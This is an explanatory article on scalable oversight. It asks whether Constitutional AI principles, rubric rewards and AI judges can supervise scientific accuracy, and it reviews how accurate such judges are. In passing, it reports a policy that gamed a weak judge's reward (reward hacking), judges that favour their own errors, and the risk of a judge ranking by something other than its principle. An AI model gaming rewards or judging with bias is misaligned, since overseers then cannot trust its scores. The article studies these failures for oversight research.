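# Can AI-written principles extend oversight to new domains such as scientific accuracy?

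## How does a written principle become a training signal?

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to answer questions usefully and refuse harmful requests. Much of this training requires a signal that separates better answers from worse ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets that signal from people. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a model to answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, they adjust the first model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

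RLHF works only as far as people can tell which answer is better. Most readers can pick the politer of two replies, but far fewer can pick the more accurate of two accounts of protein folding, and their time is expensive. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot fully check. One proposal is AI feedback, in which a language model, the judge, compares answers by a written criterion and its choices replace human labels. If the judge compares well (and picking the better of two answers may be easier than writing a good one), then moving to a new domain takes a new criterion, possibly written by a model, rather than a new team of experts.

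Suppose someone asks why spreading table salt on an icy path melts the ice. Answer A explains that the salt dissolves in the thin film of water on the ice and lowers that water's freezing point, so the ice melts even though the path is below 0 °C. Answer B gives the same explanation, correctly adds that salt stops working in severe cold, and wrongly adds that salt speeds up the melting by giving off heat as it dissolves. Table salt takes in a little heat when it dissolves in water, but the mistake is easy to believe because calcium chloride, another common de-icer, does give off heat. The principle "choose the more scientifically accurate answer" should select Answer A, even though Answer B is fuller.

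### The 2022 Constitutional AI pipeline

The standard method for turning such a sentence into a training signal comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wanted to replace some of the tens of thousands of human labels that RLHF typically uses with a short list of written principles, called the constitution. They trained for harmlessness and not for scientific accuracy, so applying their method to the salt question below extends it to a new domain.

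The first stage is critique and revision. The developer puts the salt question to a model that already follows instructions. Suppose the model produces Answer B. The developer then adds a fixed written request to identify any scientific errors in that answer, and the model writes a critique, which ideally catches the remark about heat. A further request tells the model to rewrite the answer without the errors, and the result should look more like Answer A. Bai and colleagues ran four such rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. They had to show the model worked examples because it sometimes wrote a critique where they wanted a revision. They then fine-tuned a fresh model, which means they trained it further on chosen examples. These were the revised answers from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

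When the researchers read samples from their largest model, they found some critiques reasonable but many inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals, and for large models, skipping the critique made little difference. Bad critiques may matter more in science. An overstated complaint about harm tends to produce a more cautious answer, but a mistaken complaint about chemistry could lead the model to introduce an error into Answer A, and the false version would go into the training data.

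In the second stage, the developer collects comparisons. The fine-tuned model answers each prompt twice, and the answers differ because it samples words with some randomness. The judge receives the question, one principle, and the two answers as options (A) and (B). It doesn't need to write anything, because the developer reads the probability it assigns to each option and rescales the two to add up to 1. For the salt question, the result might be 0.8 for Answer A and 0.2 for Answer B.

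Researchers call such a pair of numbers a soft label, and Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with a verdict of 1 or 0. They suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that choices it made with 80 percent confidence were right about 80 percent of the time. They also tried letting the judge reason in writing before it chose. The reasoning usually committed the judge to one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. As a crude fix, they forced these probabilities into the range from 40 to 60 percent. Letting the judge reason first has since become the more common practice, according to Lambert.

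Each comparison again used one principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Varying the principle made the next component noticeably more robust than repeating a single one did.

That component is the preference model, a reward model fitted to rankings. It gives every answer a score r, and the usual way to connect scores with comparisons is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

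A label of 0.8 for Answer A moves the gap between the two scores toward the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, about 1.4. Only the gap matters. After training on many thousands of comparisons, the preference model can score answers that the judge never saw. But the label doesn't show whether Answer B lost because of its claim about heat or because it was longer, so the preference model will pick up whatever features correlate with the judge's choices across the whole dataset.

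The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy answers a prompt, the preference model scores the answer, and the training algorithm shifts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual objective as maximising the average reward minus a penalty multiplied by a weight, β. The penalty measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, typically the one it started as. If the preference model has learned to mark down false claims about heat, the policy should gradually stop making them.

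People still wrote the principles, in what Bai and colleagues called a fairly ad hoc way, and they wrote the worked examples. They also supplied all the labels for helpfulness. The preference model learned from 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness. The pipeline removed human labelling of harm, yet crowdworkers judged the trained model at least as harmless as models trained with human harmlessness labels.

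Judging scientific accuracy would depend more on the judge's own knowledge, and less on the written principle, than judging harmlessness did. One of the harmlessness principles described the preferred response as the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. "Choose the more scientifically accurate answer" contains no chemistry, so whether the judge prefers Answer A depends on what it knows about dissolving salt.

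### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A newer procedure puts more of that knowledge into the written criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own rubric, a list of items that a judge can check one at a time. They built about 20,000 rubrics for science questions and a similar number for medical ones. For the science set, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote between 7 and 20 items per question and assigned each to one of four categories. The researchers gave each category a weight: Essential (1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) and Pitfall (0.9). A Pitfall item describes a common mistake, and an answer earns the weight by avoiding it.

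A short rubric for the salt question might look like this:

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: states that dissolved salt lowers the freezing point of water | 1.0 | met | met |
| Important: explains that the ice can therefore melt below 0 °C | 0.7 | met | met |
| Optional: mentions that salt stops working in severe cold | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Pitfall: avoids the claim that dissolving table salt gives off heat | 0.9 | met | not met |

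The reward is the weight of the items an answer meets, divided by the total weight:

reward = (sum of weights of items met) / (sum of all weights)

Answer A earns 2.6 out of 2.9, or 0.90, and Answer B earns 2.0 out of 2.9, or 0.69. The judge can score both correctly without knowing the chemistry of salt, because it only has to detect that Answer B attributes the melting partly to heat from the salt. Gunjal and colleagues made it a design rule that a grader should be able to check each item without outside knowledge of the subject.

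Whoever writes the rubric now has to supply the knowledge, though. If the writer leaves out the Pitfall item, the total weight falls to 2.0, Answer A scores 0.85, and Answer B scores a perfect 1.0. The reward then favours Answer B, which contains the error, even though the judge checked every item correctly.

Training on these scores is simpler than the 2022 pipeline because a single answer's score can serve directly as the reward, without pairs of answers or a preference model. Gunjal and colleagues had the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, write 16 answers to each prompt. A small judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored them. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each score with the others in its group of 16 and made the above-average answers more likely. In a variant, the judge saw the whole rubric at once and gave a single overall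 rating from 1 to 10. The developer then doesn't have to choose numerical weights, but it is harder to see where a score came from.

Shan and Shao treat constitutions and rubrics as the same object at different levels of detail. A constitution sets out what matters before the prompt is known, and a rubric sets out what matters for a given prompt. In probability notation, the constitution corresponds to P(R), a prior distribution over possible evaluation criteria R, and the rubric to P(R | x), the distribution once the prompt x is known. There are also options in between. Writing a rubric for every prompt costs money, and Lambert reports that developers often start from one general rubric for a whole domain and have a model fill in the finer scoring for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a fixed list of generic items for all prompts, including one that the response contains correct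 information. That item is nearly the same as the running principle, and the judge must still rely just as much on its own knowledge of chemistry to apply it.

### Who writes the criteria

"AI-written" can cover quite different amounts of AI authorship. In the 2022 pipeline, people wrote the principles and a model acted as the judge that applied them. Such human-written criteria need evidence of ranking accuracy, measured by how often the judge picks the better answer from pairs where someone has independently established which is better. If a judge told to "choose the more scientifically accurate answer" cannot do so reliably, later steps in the pipeline will not fix the problem.

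A model writes reference-guided criteria from a trusted source. For the science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, this was a reference answer to each question. Lambert reprints an instruction of this kind, in which the model receives a question and an ideal answer and must turn them into weighted items without copying large blocks of text. A model can also work from human preferences, comparing the answers people chose with those they rejected and writing down what seems to separate them. A test of reference-guided criteria has to show that the items capture what the reference contains and do not penalize a correct answer for taking another route. It should also establish where the references came from. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that stronger language models wrote some of theirs, so a human expert may not have been behind every rubric. Even criteria that passed these tests perfectly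 would cover only questions to which somebody already has a trusted answer. They would be useful for grading long free-form explanations, but would extend oversight only modestly.

Prompt-only criteria rely most on the model, which is given only the question and has to decide what a good answer must contain. Lambert also prints an instruction of this type, shorter than the other. The model could write the Pitfall item about heat only if its training had taught it both that the claim is wrong and that people make it. Evidence for prompt-only criteria therefore has to include checking the items for errors and omissions against answers the model was never given. A high rate of agreement between the model that writes the items and the model that judges answers would prove little, particularly if they are the same model. If that model had wrongly learned that table salt gives off heat, it could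 write an item that rewards the claim and then award marks for it.

A good result with human-written criteria shows that a model can apply a standard, but it does not establish that the model can set one, as prompt-only criteria require.

Anthropic now relies mostly on human-written principles. In January 2026 it replaced its earlier list of standalone principles with a new constitution for Claude, a document of more than 20,000 words that explains its reasons. The company said that Claude uses the document to produce training data for future versions, including "rankings of possible responses". Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, told Rozenshtein and Frazier on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026) that during reinforcement learning, the model can be given the full constitution and a couple of responses and asked which response accords better with the document. Its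 judgment then provides the reward. The 2022 method used the same kind of comparison, but with a principle of only a sentence or two.

People led the writing of those words. According to the acknowledgements in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Askell wrote most of the text and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, while several Claude models commented on drafts and often supplied first-draft text for the human authors. The document mostly concerns Claude's values and conduct, so training on it does not test whether a model can set standards for chemistry. Anthropic also still uses critique and revision. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had Claude reread whole conversations alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite its response to fit. They said that fully aligning a frontier model would require more than their methods,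 including a way to ensure that rewards agree with the constitution.

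## Why might the ability to rank answers be enough?

A judge that often ranks answers wrongly can still provide a useful training signal. Training uses many thousands of comparisons, and random mistakes tend to cancel out while correct verdicts add up. So a model with patchy knowledge of chemistry might still be able to make another model more accurate about chemistry. This argument depends on five premises, each supporting a different step.

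1. The judge ranks answers by the criterion better than chance. Otherwise the comparisons contain no information about which answers are better, and the later steps have nothing to work with.
2. The judge's errors are not systematic. The preference model learns from many verdicts together, which removes only the errors that vary from one verdict to the next.
3. The judge's accuracy holds for the answers that the policy produces later in training. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so its later answers may look quite unlike the ones on which anybody tested the judge.
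4. The written criterion captures what people want. This connects the developer's aim to the words of the principle. "Scientifically accurate" might not cover a misleading omission, for example.
5. The judge applies the criterion faithfully. This connects the words to the verdicts. A judge with instructions to choose the more accurate answer may in practice choose the longer one.

A judge can do well in a test of ranking accuracy without applying the criterion. If the longer answers in the test are also the more accurate ones, a judge that just picks the longer answer will score well. The same judge would pick Answer B in the salt example, despite the false claim about heat.

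### From many verdicts to one score

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other, shows how errors cancel. Suppose that Answer A is the better one, and that over many independent comparisons of this pair the judge picks it in a share q of them. Fitting the model means choosing the gap that makes those verdicts most probable, which is ordinary logistic regression, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The best fit makes the predicted probability equal to q, so

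r(A) − r(B) = ln(q / (1 − q))

When the judge ranks answers with 70 percent accuracy, the better answer scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the worse one. At 55 percent accuracy the gap is only 0.20, but the better answer still scores higher as long as the judge is right more than half the time.

Reinforcement learning can then amplify a small gap in reward between two answers. With the usual penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this form of the update. With β = 1, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of Answer A over Answer B by 7/3. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by nearly 4,800. A judge that only moderately favors the better answer can therefore produce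 a policy that gives that answer almost every time, but a moderate preference for the worse answer is amplified just as much.

A similar rule applies when the judge passes or fails one answer at a time. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO, a group-based training algorithm, using a quantity J, the share of correct answers the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. A judge that passes 80 percent of correct answers and 50 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.3. In their model, training eventually eliminates wrong answers if J is above zero, and noise mainly changes how long this takes. If J is zero, training favours neither correct nor wrong answers, and if J is below zero, wrong answers take over. They reproduced this change at zero by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards.

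In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how much noise harms training. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on short Python problems and, with probability p, reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. This shrinks the expected training signal to 1 − 2p of its noise-free strength but leaves its direction unchanged, so at a 30 percent reversal rate the model still receives 40 percent of the signal. The trained model scored about 0.89 without noise and lost only about two points at 30 percent. The losses became substantial at 40 percent and above.

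They also tried graduate-level science questions from the multiple-choice benchmark GPQA. Training with clean rewards raised the best score from 54.0 to 60.0 percent, and training with 30 percent noise raised it to 60.3 percent. Each setting was run only once. The rewards came from an answer key before noise was added, so the results are evidence about tolerance for noise, not about how well a model can judge science.

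### When the judge repeats its mistakes

Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time the model met a prompt, and they acknowledge that this does not represent persistent blind spots. Majority voting shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a judge is right 70 percent of the time and each of its verdicts on a pair is independent of the others. If the developer asks it five times and takes the majority, the result is right with probability

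10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With twenty-five votes from the independent judge, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. Another judge, given 1,000 pairs, might always get the same 700 right and the same 300 wrong. If each judge is asked once about each pair, the two look equally accurate. But if the second judge is asked five times, it repeats its verdict, so the majority is still right on only 70 percent of the pairs.

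The two judges would also train very different policies. If errors are independent, enough votes give all 1,000 pairs a score gap of about 0.85 in favor of the better answer. If errors repeat, 300 pairs get a gap in favor of the worse answer, and further comparisons widen it because the verdicts on those pairs are unanimous. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward the worse answer on those pairs.

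Developers often collect only one verdict per pair, so most of the averaging happens across similar pairs. If a judge catches false claims about heat in some pairs and misses them in others, the preference model can still learn that such claims make an answer worse. But if the judge consistently accepts the false claim that dissolving table salt gives off heat, it will prefer answers that include the claim, and the preference model will learn to reward it.

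There is good evidence that real judges repeat mistakes, especially their own. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 20 percent of another model's wrong answers would accept between 37 and 68 percent of comparable errors of its own.

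Using a different company's model as the judge should help, but it doesn't make the errors independent. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT 5.4 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash on stock-market data. Both were more than 90 percent accurate, but their remaining errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

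Plesner and colleagues got less reassuring results when they replaced the artificial noise with model judges that predicted whether code would pass its tests. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge produced a policy that peaked at 0.87, close to the 0.90 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.70 and then got worse on the real tests while the judge's scores kept rising, a pattern consistent with reward hacking. The smaller judge was less accurate and also made a different pattern of errors, and each judge was used in only one training run, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences caused the worse result. Still, tolerance for 30 percent random noise is a poor guide to how much error a developer can accept from a model judge.

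### Why judging may be easier than answering

All of this assumes the judge beats chance, including on questions the policy often gets wrong. The usual reason to expect this is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. To measure it, Song and colleagues have a model write many answers and keep those that a judge rates highly. The gap is the average quality of the kept answers minus the average quality of all the answers.

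The idea has roots in the theory of computation, where some problems seem to take a long search to solve but only a quick check to confirm a solution. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check a solution can also find one by trying candidates until one passes, so the advantage of checking is that it avoids the search. The paper adds that in open-ended work, when the check is only an approximate judgment of quality, using it to select answers raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct one.

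Explaining why salt melts ice is not much like solving a puzzle. Davidson and colleagues distinguish the computational gap between solving a puzzle and checking its solution from a factual gap, which resembles the difference between remembering a name and recognising it in a list, and from an aesthetic gap. A scientific answer can involve the first two, because the judge may have to follow a derivation and must also recognise whether individual claims are true.

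To study the factual gap, the researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to recognise the correct answer before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more gradually. GPT 5.4 showed the same difference on real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right about half the time, yet it accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of incorrect ones. Given one correct and one incorrect score to check separately, it would accept only the correct one about 70 percent of the time and only the incorrect one about 2 percent of the time. If it chose at random in the remaining cases, where it accepts both or neither, its ranking accuracy would be about 84 percent.

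A judge can also have practical advantages, even when it is the same model as the policy, and *VeriHarness* (2026) identifies several. A judge that sees more than one attempt can find where they disagree, which a model writing a single answer may miss. It can also focus on particular claims, look up evidence for them, and use a list of checks that people compiled from earlier failures. In the salt example, only Answer B mentions heat, so comparing the answers draws attention to the claim that needs checking.

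The gap may also help explain why developers train a preference model instead of training the policy directly on the comparisons. The indirect route often works better, even though passing the data through a second model can only lose information. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for this, mainly on a summarisation task. The best-supported explanation was that a fairly simple rule for recognising good answers is easier to learn from comparisons than a rule for writing them. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by that rule.

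### Where the advantage disappears

Song and colleagues found that models gained almost nothing by checking their own answers to 3,610 trivia questions. The largest model in the main comparison, Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters, answered 41 percent correctly, and filtering its answers raised this by less than one percentage point. They reasoned that checking adds little because a model either has the relevant fact or doesn't.

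This seems to conflict with the basketball result, but Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, while Song and colleagues used the models' own mistakes, which were already plausible enough for those models to produce. The trivia test is closer to AI feedback in which one model is both policy and judge. It also used older models. Davidson and colleagues found that the gap between recognising and recalling facts is widest for those with moderate coverage in the training data. Models can do neither with very obscure facts and both with very familiar ones. For scientific accuracy, that would mean the judge helps most with material that has moderate coverage in the policy's training data and least with obscure specialist facts.

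*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a related weakness, that a model judged answers less reliably on the queries where it most needed help. The model tried to repair corrupted answers, sometimes with feedback from a user, and then acted as the judge. On queries where it could also make the repair unaided, it preferred the version written with feedback 87.7 percent of the time. On queries where it needed the feedback, this fell to 72.2 percent, which is still well above chance.

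Scientific knowledge also changes, and judges may not keep up. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to a question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Writers of new material seldom state that an earlier claim is now wrong, so a judge could accept both a current medical recommendation and the one it replaced. More reasoning did not close the gap in their tests of commercial models. Smaller versions of those models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones, which is a weakness if they are used as judges to save money.

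Weak models can fail to judge answers even when the check is simple. Song and colleagues tested models on 4-by-4 sudoku, where checking a solution only requires looking for repeated digits. Among the Qwen-2 models, only the one with 72 billion parameters benefited from filtering, which raised the share of puzzles it solved from 9 percent to about 26 percent. On school mathematics, the share of errors that filtering removed rose steadily with the computing power used in pre-training, at least with the more stable ways of asking for a verdict. Direct training may also help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after training on that task.

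However, a stronger policy is harder to judge. When Song and colleagues kept the judge fixed and replaced the policy with a more capable one, filtering helped less because the remaining errors were harder to detect. The judge's accuracy may therefore fall later in training, since an improving policy will make fewer of the obvious mistakes that the judge handled well.

An advantage in judging also doesn't carry over to writing the criterion. A model that writes a principle or rubric has to come up with everything that matters, while a judge only has to assess the answers it is given. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) therefore treats writing a specification as generation and applying one as judgment. But judging isn't always easier than generating, and the paper also cites research on software tests in which models were better at writing correct checks than at identifying them.

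An older experiment also suggests that models can sometimes detect a flaw without being able to describe it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to write summaries, judge whether a summary had flaws, and describe those flaws (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear trend toward critiques catching up with the models' ability to tell good summaries from bad ones. A judge model may therefore rank two answers correctly for reasons it could not have written into a rubric.

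### How a model can learn from its own rankings

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability p. The developer samples two independent answers and keeps the one that the judge prefers. If both are correct or both are wrong, the judge's choice makes no difference to accuracy. If only one is correct, the judge keeps it with probability q. The kept answer is therefore correct with probability

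p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

With p at 30 percent and q at 70 percent, this comes to 38.4 percent. Training the policy to imitate the answers the judge kept would raise its accuracy from 30 percent toward 38 percent, even though nobody supplied a correct answer. The judge and the policy can be the same model, because the improvement comes from knowledge the model uses more reliably when comparing answers than when writing them.

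The last part of the formula also shows that there is no gain if q is one half, and that the policy gets worse if q is lower. There is also no gain if p is 0, because a judge cannot select a correct answer that the policy never writes. Rad and colleagues found the same limit when they analyzed reinforcement learning. Training can make occasional good answers common, but it cannot reliably create them if the model never produces any. Song and colleagues add that the updated model has to match the quality of the selected answers, which in their experience it usually does.

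If q stayed at 70 percent, a second round would take the policy from 38 to about 48 percent, and enough rounds would bring it close to 100. But Song and colleagues found that the benefit fell almost to zero after two or three rounds on school mathematics, in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policies' answers also became less varied. The policies were more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. The researchers suspect that the judge failed to recognise some rare correct answers, so the policy settled on wrong ones. Self-ranking can bring out knowledge a model already has, but further progress needs new information, for example from an experiment, a trusted source or a judge with information the policy lacks.

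### How the 2022 researchers tested the judge

Bai and colleagues used 438 pairs of responses, covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to test whether models could pick the better one. They took 221 pairs from earlier work, in which the researchers had written the conversations and ranked the responses themselves. Models already got well over 90 percent of these right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs. These dealt mainly with subtle questions of harmlessness, and in some an evasive reply counted as worse than a harmless and helpful one.

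Accuracy rose with model size, and it improved significantly when the larger models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. The largest language models, with 52 billion parameters, did not quite match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, but the trend suggested that bigger ones would. For the kind of conversations in the test, these results solidly support the premise that a judge can beat chance.

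The researchers also sampled five pieces of reasoning for each pair and averaged the resulting probabilities, which produced only a small further gain. If a judge is right 80 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five verdicts should be right about 94 percent of the time. The small gain is a hint that many errors were systematic, with the judge mostly making the same mistakes in each sample.

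Bai and colleagues stated that good test results would not be enough as models improved. They thought AI supervision might work for more powerful systems, but the supervisor's capability would have to "scale proportionally with the capabilities of the actor", and the supervisor would have to remain "aligned with our intended goals and constraints". A judge that meets the first condition might stay accurate as the policy changes. The second condition requires more than knowledge, because a capable judge could understand a principle and still rank answers by something else.

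The 438 pairs were fixed, so they could not show whether accuracy would hold up during training. As a precaution, Bai and colleagues collected the training comparisons from the same model that reinforcement learning would start from, expecting its answers to resemble the policy's at least in the early stages. For later stages, they suggested repeatedly updating the preference model with new AI feedback on the policy's latest answers. This would keep the preference model current, but it would not help if the judge could no longer tell which of the new answers was better.

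The test also did not cover specialist science. The people who wrote it could decide for themselves which reply was more harmless or less evasive, and a model can learn much about such judgments from ordinary writing. But choosing between two accounts of protein folding may depend on a single fact that appears in only a few papers, and a high score on the 438 pairs is weak evidence that the judge knows that fact.

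## How well can AI judges tell accurate science from inaccurate?

How accurate AI judges are depends on the task. When one of two answers to a difficult question is objectively correct, the best models of 2026 pick it more than 90 percent of the time. But when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had no source to check and had to say whether a general answer contained a false statement, it agreed with human labels only 56 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent on either task.

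Researchers can measure an AI judge's accuracy only on answers they have checked independently of the judge. Some ask specialists to mark the errors in existing answers. Others insert errors into text they believe is accurate, which is cheaper, but these errors may differ from the ones models make on their own.

### Flaws in worked solutions

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, used both approaches. They gave models long worked solutions and asked whether each was correct or flawed. For medicine, language models had answered exam questions chosen to elicit errors, which clinicians then marked. For graduate-level science, experts wrote flawed solutions to questions from the GPQA benchmark, which were used alongside correct ones. For mathematics, a model wrote both the correct and the flawed solutions. For surgery, clinicians labelled individual sentences.

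The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct solutions it recognised. F1 has no fixed chance level, so the last two columns show the scores a judge would get on the same mix of items by guessing at random or by calling everything correct.

| Material | Items | Best model | Random guessing | Calling everything correct |
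|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 222 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Graduate-level science | 382 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 190 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Surgery, by sentence | 1,813 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

The judges in this test date from late 2024 to May 2025, several model generations ago, but the best were clearly better than chance on all four sets. A judge that never found a mistake would get 0.81 on the surgery set, so the surgery score is less impressive than it looks. A single clinician scored only 0.55 on the medical exam questions, but a majority vote of three clinicians scored 0.94 on a sample of the surgery sentences, matching the best model. The comparison with one clinician probably understates what medical experts can do.

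Recchia and colleagues also asked the judges to name the error in each flawed solution, and had another model compare each description with the expert's. OpenAI's o3 named the first error in 69 percent of the flawed science solutions. GPT-4o told sound science solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 did, but it was worse at naming the errors. A judge can therefore reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. In a ranking, that verdict looks the same as any other success, but the judge may miss the same error in a different answer.

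Judges had the most trouble when a bad argument reached a true conclusion. One programming test used arguments that were right about whether a program worked but relied on faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40 percent of them, and human experts in 26 percent. A judge of scientific answers may likewise overlook poor reasoning when the final answer looks right.

### Choosing between two answers

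JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs, comes closer to what AI feedback requires. Its questions cover specialist knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did only marginally better than guessing, according to *Xpertbench* (2026), but newer models do much better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the 350 pairs that GPT-4o had written. GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored 71.7 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 88.9 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 93.1 percent. The error rate fell by about three-quarters between GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

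A 2024 model wrote the wrong answers in these pairs. Song and colleagues found that a fixed judge helps less when a stronger policy writes the answers, so a developer training a 2026 policy should expect the judge's accuracy to be below 93 percent.

Cheaper judges also fall further behind stronger ones on science than on ordinary conversation. Li and colleagues mainly tested JEV, a fast commercial judge that returns probabilities without written reasoning. It came within about two points of GPT-6 Astra when judging the quality of chat replies and whether supplied evidence supported an answer, but trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Li and colleagues describe this as a difference between verdicts a judge can read off the text and verdicts it must derive. A developer who tests a cheap judge on everyday questions could easily overestimate how well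 it will grade physics.

RewardBench 2 is harder because the judge usually has to find one good answer among four, which makes chance 25 percent. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the benchmark's 1,865 cases, which include subsets on factuality, mathematics, safety and following instructions. On a sample of 100 cases, Li and colleagues measured 75 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 79 percent for Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters. The sample is too small to rank the two. The 75 percent score is closer to the JudgeBench score than it seems, because the correct answer has to beat three rivals. If those three comparisons were independent, a judge would need to get about 91 percent of them right to pick the correct answer 75 percent of the time.

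The SciArena-Eval benchmark from *SciArena* (2025) measures how often an AI judge agrees with an expert's vote for the better of two answers. It contains 2,000 pairs of long answers based on the research literature, 500 from each of four disciplines. The researchers excluded ties and balanced the votes, so guessing gives 50 percent. The benchmark tests accuracy only indirectly, because an expert may prefer an answer that covers more ground or cites more useful papers, even if both answers are accurate. A judge could therefore improve its score without getting any better at detecting false claims.

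### Errors in research papers

A strong model may be able to work out the answers to these benchmark questions, but a flaw in research may lie in how an experiment supports its claim. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from prominent machine-learning papers and had a language model plant one flaw in each, typically by changing about 2 percent of the words. The flawed version might give one method more tuning than its rival, or let test data leak into training. The judge saw both versions and had to choose the sounder design.

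Ebadian and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the judge chose the original both times, so guessing would score 25 percent. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9 percent on 1,858 pairs. Fable 5, also from Anthropic, declined to answer 7.8 percent of pairs in at least one order and scored 79.6 percent on those it judged. When each presentation was counted separately, the two models were right 86 to 88 percent of the time, while guessing would score 50 percent.

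The difference between the two scores shows how often the order of the two designs decided the verdict. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was right in about 66 percent of single presentations but in both orders on only 43 percent of pairs. Its choice therefore changed with the order on about 46 percent of pairs, and it chose the flawed design both times on about 11 percent. A developer who asked in both orders and kept only the consistent verdicts would get labels that were about 80 percent correct, but would lose almost half the pairs, probably including many of the ones where the policy most needs correction.

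Scoring one design at a time was harder still. When Opus 5 rated each design separately from 0 to 100, the original got the higher score in 68.8 percent of pairs, with chance at 50 percent. Every model's accuracy was 4 to 19 points lower than when it chose between two designs. This drop matters for rubric training, which usually scores single answers. Ebadian and colleagues gave the judge a fixed rubric for each pair, but this did not close the gap.

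These figures may be too low as a guide to practice, because the researchers removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. They also estimate, from a review by people with graduate training in the field, that only 86 percent of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes are not mistakes. But the figures may also be too high, because a person reviewing a new proposal has no clean copy to compare it with, and real proposals can have several weaknesses at once.

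Finding errors in a whole paper has no natural chance level, because a system that flagged every sentence would catch every error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and tested whether leading models and two commercial review tools could find them. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. Combining the systems' results would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

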